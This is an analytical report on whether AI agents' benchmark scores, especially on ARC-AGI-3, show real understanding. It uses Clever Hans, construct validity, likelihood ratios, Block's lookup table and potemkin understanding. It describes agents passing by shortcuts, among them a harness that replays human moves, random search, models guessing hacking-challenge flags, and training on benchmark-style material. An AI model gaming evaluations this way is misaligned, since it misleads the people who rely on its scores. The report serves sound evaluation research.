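# Do high benchmark scores show that an AI agent understands the intended concept?

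## From a benchmark score to a claim about understanding

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic. When its owner, Mr. von Osten, asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with a forefoot and was usually correct. Hans could not read, count or do arithmetic, and psychologists now speak of a "Clever Hans effect" when a subject gets answers right by picking up cues from the tester. A similar problem comes up with AI agents, which are AI systems that act in steps and see the result of each step before choosing the next. People test agents on games, websites and programming jobs, and often conclude that a high-scoring agent understands something. Sometimes it does, but an agent can also pass a test without grasping the idea behind it, or fail despite grasping it.

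### How Pfungst found the cue

Strangers got right answers from Hans while von Osten was away, so the obvious suspicion, fraud, was probably wrong. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched the horse and found no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the group had never said so. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then started a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

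The first step was to ask questions to which nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes showing the horse cards with numerals on them, turned so that no person could see them. He mixed these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame a bad run on tiredness or strange conditions. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew it, and in 8% of the 49 where nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the men repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 right.

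So the horse needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst next tested which sense it came through. He fitted Hans with large blinders and found that 89% of the answers were right when Hans could see the questioner, but only 6% when he could not. Smaller blinders had given a less clear result, because Hans strained to see the questioner and could perhaps see over the edge. Other people had used makeshift screens of that sort and had become convinced that the horse did not need to see anyone.

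Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking Hans a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, which prompted him to start tapping. When the taps reached the expected number, their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and got 14. If he bent down to write a note, Hans started tapping without being asked a question.

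Spectators had also read meaning into the way Hans tapped. He tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and he sometimes seemed about to tap once too often and then change his mind. Pfungst traced both habits to the questioner. Von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, and the further he leaned, the faster Hans tapped. When the questioner jerked his head slightly late, Hans had already begun another tap, and he drew his hoof back. Close observation misled the spectators because they did not know which movements mattered.

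### The parts of an agent test

Testing an AI agent involves more parts, so there are more places where a cue like the head jerk can go unnoticed. The *environment* is the game, website, codebase or simulation in which the agent acts. The *harness* is the software between the AI model and the environment that passes observations to the model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. (Usage varies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call the tools and prompts around the model a "scaffold" and use "harness" for the machinery that runs and grades the test.) The *grader* is the program, person or model that decides whether the agent passed. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The *intended concept* is the idea or rule that the designers meant a task to require. In von Osten's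 courtyard, the intended concept was arithmetic, and the grader was the questioner, who also gave away the answers.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which the agent has to work out the concept for itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public and the rest private. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a series of levels, the first of which is an easy tutorial. The agent is told to win but gets no other instructions or goal. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and it must find out by trying these actions what they do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so that a player can rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game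 for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. The score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *Recordings & Replays*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, the system records every run through the official online interface or benchmarking harness, and users of the local toolkit can switch recording on. The files contain each action, any reasoning the agent submitted and, unless the user leaves them out, the frames of the game. This step-by-step record, which anyone with access can play back, is called a *replay*.

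### Three premises

Suppose an agent does well on these games and someone concludes that it understands them. The step from the score to that conclusion needs at least three premises:

1. The agent earned its passes under the conditions the designers meant.
2. An agent without the intended concept would seldom pass.
3. An agent that passes by means of the concept will also succeed on other tasks that need it.

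Hans fails the first, since nobody meant the questioner to signal the answer. Those signals let a horse that knew no arithmetic pass nearly every time, so Hans fails the second as well. But a test can pass the first and still fail the second. A quiz with two options per question can run as designed, with no leaks or marking errors, and people who know nothing will still get about half of it right. An agent may also succeed, without exploiting any fault in the test, by following a rule that happens to fit the cases it is given. Kirgis and colleagues treat all these problems as one link in a chain, the link from score to capability, and say that shortcuts can inflate a score just as faults in the test can deflate it. It seems worth splitting their link in two because the repairs differ. Fixing a faulty grader stops an agent from exploiting it, but doesn't help when an agent follows the wrong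 rule without exploiting anything.

The second premise is hard to check, because the designers have to think of every way of passing without the concept. They can measure some of these, such as luck. *ARC-AGI-3* sets a limit on it: random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, with some tolerance for the tutorial levels. This is sensible, but an agent that lacks the concept need not play at random. It can search, remember, or notice a pattern that nobody intended. The group that examined Hans in September 1904 had a similar problem. Its members ruled out the signals they knew about but missed the one Hans was responding to, because it was new to them.

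Whether the third premise is needed depends on the claim. A claim about which agent gets furthest in these 135 games doesn't need it, but a claim that an agent understands a concept normally does, because it implies something about tasks outside the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar step, from capability to real-world usefulness, which can fail even when the score measures capability accurately. The same caution applies to near-perfect scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

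### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because they cannot directly observe much of what they want to measure. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks may only need the scores to predict good work, and can check this by comparing the scores with the work. A test of anxiety or intelligence cannot be checked this way, because nobody has a perfect measure of either to compare it with. The degree to which such a test measures the quality it is said to measure is its *construct validity*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account of the idea, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct comes with statements that a person who has the attribute will, with some probability, act in a certain way in a certain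 situation.

In their main example, suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations, such as academic ambition. These explanations predict different results. If the test measures ambition, a threat to the students' money should produce a different result from a threat to their grades, and the scores should correlate with career aims. If the scores have almost no relation to career aims or social class, but do correlate with how tense friends say a person is, these findings together favor anxiety over ambition, though no single correlation settles the question.

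For AI agents, the construct is the intended concept, and a rival reading is any other way of passing the same tasks. Cronbach and Meehl also write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same ARC-AGI-3 score might be good evidence that an agent can plan twenty moves ahead and poor evidence that it has grasped why a move works, so a claim that the benchmark is valid has to specify the inference. They also argue that when coaching raises a pupil's scores, the test is tracking something real if the pupil's schoolwork improves too, but is a poor measure of the ability if only the scores go up. Similarly, if developers trained an agent on thousands of lookalike tasks, whether its score shows understanding depends on how it does elsewhere, which is the third premise again.

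They also recommend watching people take the test. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical competence but the errors show that students often misread the questions, a low score may reflect trouble with reading rather than with mathematics. Replays make this kind of observation possible with agents. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses them to identify where a model formed a hypothesis and where it abandoned a correct one.

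### How much one pass is worth

The second premise says that agents without the concept would "seldom" pass, and it is possible to put a number on how much hangs on that word. Call a task *diagnostic* to the degree that this ratio is large:

P(pass | has the concept) ÷ P(pass | lacks the concept)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an agent with the concept passes the benchmark, divided by the probability that an agent without it passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the agent has the concept by this ratio.

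In an example with invented figures, an observer starts with a 0.3 probability that an agent has the concept, which is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Agents that have the concept pass the test 95% of the time. If half of the agents that lack it also pass, one pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. That raises them to about 0.81, a probability of 0.45, so the observer still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the agent lacks the concept. If only 1% of the agents that lack it pass, the same behavior and score multiply the odds by 95, to about 41, which is a probability of 0.98.

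Pfungst's trials with the numeral cards give a rough real example. A horse that could read numerals would presumably score about 98% whether or not the questioner knew the answer. Hans could not read them, and he scored 98% when the questioner knew the answer and 8% when nobody did. The ratio of the reading horse's score to Hans's is therefore about 1 in the ordinary trials, where a right answer gave the audience no evidence that he could read, and about 12 in the trials where nobody knew. The ratio rose because the same cards were much harder to answer without reading them when nobody knew the answer.

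Passing a weak task many times may add little evidence, because passes by one agent on similar tasks are usually not independent. If ten passes were independent, a ratio of 1.9 would compound to roughly 600 and raise the probability from 0.3 to more than 0.99. But whatever let an agent without the concept pass the first task will probably let it pass the next one, just as a single head movement got Hans through reading, addition and questions about musical notes. A benchmark with a thousand tasks and one unnoticed shortcut may therefore provide little more evidence than a single task. Cronbach and Meehl make a related point about evidence in general, that successful predictions about very different things count for more than successful predictions about similar ones.

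This calculation doesn't give a real agent's probability of understanding, because the denominator of the ratio is usually unknown and the starting 0.3 is a guess. But the ratio shows which quantity to argue about. Raising an agent's score from 90% to 95% barely changes the ratio, while finding an easy way to pass without the concept can bring it down to about 1.

### From failure to lack of understanding

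People also infer from a failed test that an agent lacks the concept. This inference requires that the harness gave the agent what it needed, that the grader accepted correct work, and that agents with the concept seldom fail the test. If the claim is that the agent lacks the concept altogether, the agent must also fail other tasks that require it. Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to read a result that goes against a prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. Evaluators should address all three before concluding that the agent lacks the concept.

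When an agent's score may not reflect its understanding, the harness is often the first thing to check. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* contrasts the simple harness that ARC Prize chose, partly to make comparisons between models fairer, with the harnesses that commercial developers tune to each model's features and quirks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a variant of one game, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The 0.0% cannot have meant that the model was unable to perceive the grid or use the controls. But some of the understanding behind the 97.1% may have been the researchers', because ARC Prize attributes such gains to handcrafted strategy, and in another game the same model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Grading errors can also distort scores. Kirgis and colleagues mention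 a scoring bug in a set of tasks called HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for the model Sonnet 4.5.

The invented figures from before show why someone who checks only whether passes are trustworthy will overlook a fault of this kind. The stronger task is passed by 95% of agents with the concept and 1% of the others, so an agent that fails it has only a 0.02 probability of having the concept. Now suppose a fault in the harness ruins half of all runs, regardless of what the agent knows. Both pass rates halve, so their ratio is still 95, and a pass still raises the probability to 0.98. But an agent that fails now has a 0.18 probability of having the concept, about nine times the earlier figure.

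## What it means to understand the concept a task tests

The likelihood ratio compares agents that have a concept with agents that lack it, so it is hard to use without some idea of what having a concept means. There are at least three accounts. On the behavioural account, an agent understands a concept if it can do the right thing in every case the concept covers. On the internal account, this success must also come from a rule or a *world model*. A world model is an agent's internal or written description of how its environment works, from which it can predict what an action will do. The strictest account requires something more, such as conscious experience, which an agent could lack even if it had all the right behaviour and internal mechanisms.

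### Who holds each account

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with whether it can pass a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A year earlier, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had written that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not causes. Michael Dummett held in 1976 that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would have implicit knowledge of how the language works, regardless of what was inside it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) discusses all three and rejects their view.

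Block thinks internal processing matters, but he claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe what internal mechanisms understanding might involve. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and distinguish three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal representation links the many descriptions of a thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects such representations into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact rule that connects them.

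*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is a recent example of the strictest account. It accepts that these models have functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have "human-like, embodied, experiential understanding". In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued more generally that manipulating symbols is never enough for thought.

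### Block's lookup table

Block starts by repairing the behavioural account, so that he is not attacking a weak version of it. Turing's judge has to go, because people are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist with a few keyword tricks, was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block also replaces the *disposition* to behave intelligently with the *capacity* to do so, since a paralysed person has the capacity but cannot exercise it. The repaired account says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. His argument against it runs as follows:

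1. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large, clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A very simple machine can converse from this list. When someone types sentence A, it picks any string that begins with A and types the second sentence, B. If the answer is C, it finds a string that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence, and so on.
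4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything a person types within the hour, and the behavioural account has to call it intelligent.
5. But the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

If all this is right, no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, and it matters how an agent produces its replies.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Block supports it with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, by passing each grandmaster's moves on to the other. Once we know his method, the games are no evidence that he is clever. Block adds that a machine with the same table would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it, because all it does is look things up, so copying is not quite the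 problem. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article whose subtitle calls Block's argument unsound, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, a behaviourist can also deny that the machine is intelligent.

A more obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might use a hundred such sentences, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because the behavioural account is a claim about what intelligence *is*. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but concedes that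 for a long enough test the table might have to be so large that it would collapse into a black hole.

This seems a good defence of his philosophical claim, but a poor one if the question is what we can infer from a test result. Someone who tests an agent wants to know about the agents that might actually be taking the test. If no lookup table could cover a domain, success throughout it is evidence that the agent is doing something other than looking up answers.

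Block also considers whether new questions, such as one about the latest events in the Middle East, would expose the table. He replies that an intelligent person may know nothing of the news, as Robinson Crusoe didn't. The programmers could also update the tape. Nothing typed within the hour can be new to his machine, because the programmers have listed everything. But any table that people can build for a large domain will have gaps, and a question that falls into one will expose the table. Daniel Dennett suggested adding this practical limit to the definition, so that intelligence means replying sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this puts a condition on the inner workings, which is what he was arguing for. The behavioural account can therefore be wrong as a definition and still be a sound basis for testing, as long as the tests go well beyond what anyone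 could have stored.

### A program that replays human games

The table is easy to build when the domain is small. *ARC-AGI-3* announced an open-source "harness" that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, which requires no understanding of the games. Replaying works because the game engine carries out recorded actions faithfully, which the developers check by running known wins and losses through it.

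Block's machine needs a reply to everything an interrogator might say. A game that responds in the same way each time needs only one winning sequence, and ARC Prize had plenty. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released 342 step-by-step human replays of the public games, including wins on every one. The scoring rule doesn't get in the way either. An agent's score on a level is the square of the human baseline divided by its own number of actions, up to a cap, and the baseline is roughly the median player. A recording that matches the baseline on every level therefore scores 100%. (ARC Prize also has an entry called "Human Intelligence Harness" on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, at 95.3% on the public games. This may be a version of the same program.)

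ARC Prize released the program to make the point that a score on its benchmark's public games does not measure general intelligence. ARC Prize will not put such scores on its official leaderboard. The private games use mostly different mechanics, so a program that only replays public games has no moves to replay in them.

Unlike the playback program, which scored 100%, GPT-6 Astra earned its 99.9% on private games. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program for a maze game with moving guards. The program included a script that checked its predictions against what happened, whereas the playback program makes no predictions.

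### What a world model adds

Astra's notes look like good evidence on the internal account, but it is unclear what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, and that even a policy, the mapping from situations to actions, can be seen as containing a model of the world. If every agent has a world model in this sense, requiring one would not rule out any agent.

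Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the term a precise meaning. For them a world model is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that an agent must have learned one if it does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals with several steps. Let *n* be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and *δ* the rate at which it falls short of the best possible agent. Then a transition that really has probability *P* can be recovered from the agent's choices with an error of at most

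√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and a *δ* of 0.1, this error bound is about 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. The method asks the agent to achieve either of two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal the transition probabilities. The proof assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent can see in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers environments that the agent can't see in full. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals for the next step.

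This narrows the gap between the first two accounts, since broad enough success guarantees a world model in this sense. But it doesn't answer Block's objection, because the theorem holds whatever the agent is made of. A gigantic table that met the conditions would also contain a world model, and Block would say that the table still wasn't intelligent.

Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to tell whether it has stored a table of answers or learned a rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on the model Claude 3 Sonnet that found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active when the bridge came up in different languages and in pictures, and it reached its strongest activity only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was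 the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's answers and was not just correlated with the topic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar evidence from games, where researchers read the state of a board from a model's internal activity and changed its moves by editing that representation.

The answer may also differ between tasks or stages of training. In "grokking", a model seems only to memorise examples for a long stretch of training, then quite suddenly starts to get new cases right, usually while becoming simpler internally. Beckmann and Queloz think that rules and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model, so they would ask which mechanism the model uses for a given task. This can be hard to determine for agents. In the run where Astra scored 99.9%, the harness preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

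### Whether understanding needs more

One of Block's own examples suggests that even the right machinery might not be enough. He imagines a robot double of you with a tiny person inside who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The person inside uses the manual to work out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. Nobody inside the robot understands the question. Searle's argument uses a similar case.

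William Lycan objects that examples of this kind would work against people too. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's sensory cortex, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this had anything to do with experience. Block thinks he can change his example to avoid the objection, but he admits that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He also disagrees with Searle, because he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

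I don't think a benchmark can settle this.

A robot that behaved exactly like a person in every situation would get the same score as the person whether or not it experienced anything, so the score isn't evidence of experience or of its absence. A benchmark can at best measure functional understanding, which an agent may have even on the strict account.

### Potemkin understanding

Even functional understanding is difficult to test, because exams that work for people may not work for models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why. People can misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which tend to be systematic. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will catch the mistake.

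They define this formally. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each string valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. In the likelihood ratio, the probability that a person who lacks the concept passes is therefore zero. This need not hold for a model, which may misunderstand in ways that no person does. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake Potemkin villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f\**.

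Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept a model defined correctly, they had it classify examples, generate new ones, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that the model gets wrong. For classification they doubled it, so that guessing between two options gives a rate of 1.

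| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent in their mistakes. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate query said which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. In a third test, models that had correctly answered a benchmark question wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time, which the paper doubles to give a rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as right.

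*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them, and that the study has no human baseline. It also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse, and that the psychology examples came from 40 Reddit posts. The post mistakenly halves all the rates in the main table, although only the classification rates were doubled. Even with these lower figures, it accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

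The most serious of these problems is the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but without data on people they cannot say how unusual the overall pattern is. They partly answer the worry that giving one correct definition is too easy a test of understanding: when they also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the reported rates are a poor guide to how current models perform, but the argument that a test validated on people may not be valid for models doesn't depend on those rates.

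### Three hard cases

Asking for a definition can also be too hard a test. Most people speak their first language well but could not state its grammar, so they would fail a test that required them to. Dummett would still credit them with implicit knowledge, and the internal account can agree if something in their heads serves the same function as the rules. For the same reason, an agent that plays a game well but explains it badly may still understand it.

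GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem. It then recognised that its words did not rhyme. GPT-4o seems to have had part of the concept, since it could state the rule and check a case but could not reliably produce one. It lacked the concept if understanding requires *f* to equal *f\** everywhere, but that standard is so strict that a person who made one odd mistake would also fail it. Some of the failure may come from a lack of skill, just as many people can recognise a good sonnet but not write one, so it is worth testing recognition and production separately.

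Finally, an agent's concept might differ from ours and work equally well. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, until psychologists discover that their minds work quite differently. One species might reason directly in its spoken language, while the other first translates everything into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His argument rules out only certain kinds of processing, so it doesn't commit him to denying this. Similarly, we should not count Astra's private shorthand against it. We should worry if an agent's concept matches ours on the tested examples but differs on other cases.

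### A working criterion

In the rest of this report, an agent understands a concept to the degree that it succeeds when a task's surface features change but the concept stays the same, and changes its behaviour when the concept changes.

The first half is close to a proposal by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (December 2024), she argues that a major purpose of abstraction is to generalise, so a test should include variations on a task, variations on its concept, and the same concept in other domains. Her example is a neural network that scored very highly at the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network did far worse. It had apparently learned which action to take for each arrangement of pixels, without forming a general concept of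 a paddle or a ball.

The playback program shows why the second half is needed. If someone changed all the colours in a public game, the program would still win, because it doesn't use the screen. It would seem to understand the game very well if we applied only the first half. But it would keep making the same moves even if the rules changed so that those moves no longer worked. The two halves resemble the tests for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which had to respond to the bridge in all its forms and have its strongest responses only to the bridge.

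The criterion is behavioural, so Block's complete table would satisfy it. This is a real problem for defining understanding but a small one for testing agents, provided that the changed tasks, or *variants*, are too numerous and too unpredictable for anyone to have stored the answers. Evidence from inside an agent is still useful because it can suggest how the agent will handle variants that nobody has tried.

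Success also has to be defined by what the agent can do under fair conditions, in line with Block's distinction between a capacity and a disposition. An agent may have the concept and still fail every variant because its harness loses its notes halfway through a game. What counts as a surface change depends on the claim. Moving the paddle is a surface change if the claim is that an agent understands Breakout, but not if the claim is only that it can play the version it was trained on.

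## Success by luck, search, stored answers or a faulty grader

An agent can pass a task without understanding the intended concept if it gets lucky, tries actions until something works, uses an answer it has stored or found, or has a grader that accepts an incorrect result. Each of these possibilities lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass. Designers can sometimes calculate the effect of luck exactly. The other effects are harder to measure, and most of what people know about them comes from reading records of individual runs.

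### Luck

A lucky agent wins by actions it had no reason to prefer. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how the benchmark's builders estimate the chance of this, using software that tries the allowed actions from the start of a level. Each distinct state of the game, including anything hidden from the player, becomes a point in a graph, and each action becomes an arrow from one state to the next. Sequences of moves that lead to the same state end at the same point, so the graph is much smaller than a list of every possible game. The software stops when it has covered the level or reached a limit on time or size.

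The chance that random play wins can be calculated from the arrows in the graph. The chance is 1 for a winning state and 0 for a losing one. For any other state, it is the average of the chances for the states that the available actions lead to, because a random player is equally likely to choose each action. For the first level of a game called ls20, the chance from the starting position is exactly 1 in 355. If the graph is unfinished, treating every unexplored branch as a loss gives a lower bound, and treating every one as a win gives an upper bound.

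This is a tutorial level, so it can be easier than the builders' usual limit of 1 in 10,000. Even a small chance adds up if the agent can keep trying. If one try wins with probability *p*, the chance of at least one win in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1,000 tries, random play has about a 94% chance of beating the first level of ls20 at least once, and about a 10% chance for a level exactly at the limit. The builders therefore also run random play for a million steps and check that it beats no level beyond the tutorial.

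Repeating the test is usually enough to expose luck. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each of five levels would win all five on the first try about once in 10^20 games. A large number of possible answers also makes a lucky guess less likely. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, found that all 14 models it examined had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none had ever guessed right.

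### Search

An agent that searches tries many actions in the environment, records the results and uses them to decide what to try next. If a level has few enough states, searching will eventually win it whether or not the agent understands the game.

ARC Prize saw a lot of this in a contest it held in summer 2025, before the full benchmark came out. Entrants practised on three public games, and ARC Prize then tested their agents on three hidden ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winner was StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit at Tufa Labs. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those more often. In one public game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. Most human play on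 the public games fit on an ARC Prize chart that stopped at 600 actions.

The runner-up, another search agent, completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%. An entry built around a language model completed only 5 levels but scored 8.04%, because the scoring rule rewarded it for using far fewer actions. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

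The clearest example of search without understanding is an agent that needs no training at all. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it works:

1. It divides the screen into single-coloured pieces and ignores anything that looks like a status bar.
2. It ranks the pieces by how much they look like buttons, using their size, shape and colour.
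3. It records each state it reaches and the result of each action it tries there.
4. If the current state has a promising action that it hasn't tried, it tries one at random. Otherwise it takes the shortest known path to a state that does.
5. When it runs out of promising actions, it moves on to less promising ones.

In five runs of eight hours each, this agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. It had solved only 12 in the contest, which covered the three hidden games, because a bug sometimes made it reset the game over and over. Rudakov and colleagues also compared agents limited to 4,000 actions per game. On the hidden games, an agent that chose its actions at random solved 6 levels, while the contest's best language-model entry had solved 5. One level is a small difference, and the language-model result comes from a single run, but the level counts alone give no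 reason to think that the language model understood the games better than a random player.

The graph-search agent has a world model of a sort, a record that can be used to predict exactly what every action it has tried will do. But the record is of no use in a state the agent hasn't visited, so the agent has to begin again at each new level, even if a person would recognise the same rules. Some of its success also came from its designers' knowledge of what buttons tend to look like.

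Search is fairly easy to recognise by the number of actions it takes and by where it fails. The graph-search agent got stuck at the third level of ls20 and the sixth level of another game because there were too many states to explore. It also relies on the same action always having the same result and on seeing the whole game state.

By contrast, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in one configuration, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This practically rules out blind search within the games. Astra could still have searched outside them, because the benchmark doesn't count calculations that leave the game unchanged, and Astra wrote search programs when it could run code. But an agent can only plan moves this way if it can predict what the game will do, and learning to do so is a large part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

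### Answers from training

An agent may also have an answer before the test begins. In the simplest case, it memorised the test items or their solutions from its training data. The program that replays human wins on the public ARC-AGI-3 games also relies on stored answers, but without any training. Designers can prevent this by keeping tasks private or by writing new ones after the model's training ends.

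Private tasks offer less protection if they closely resemble public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model invents puzzles in the style of the benchmark, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. If the developer repeats this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will be close to one it has seen. The model may then have little left to work out, even though it hasn't memorised the answer.

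ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmarks in the series. In these, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models receive the grids as arrays of digits, and ARC Prize's prompt doesn't mention the benchmark or say which colour each digit represents. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours in its reasoning, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize (2025) took this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but said it could not tell whether the material was included intentionally or exactly how much it helped.

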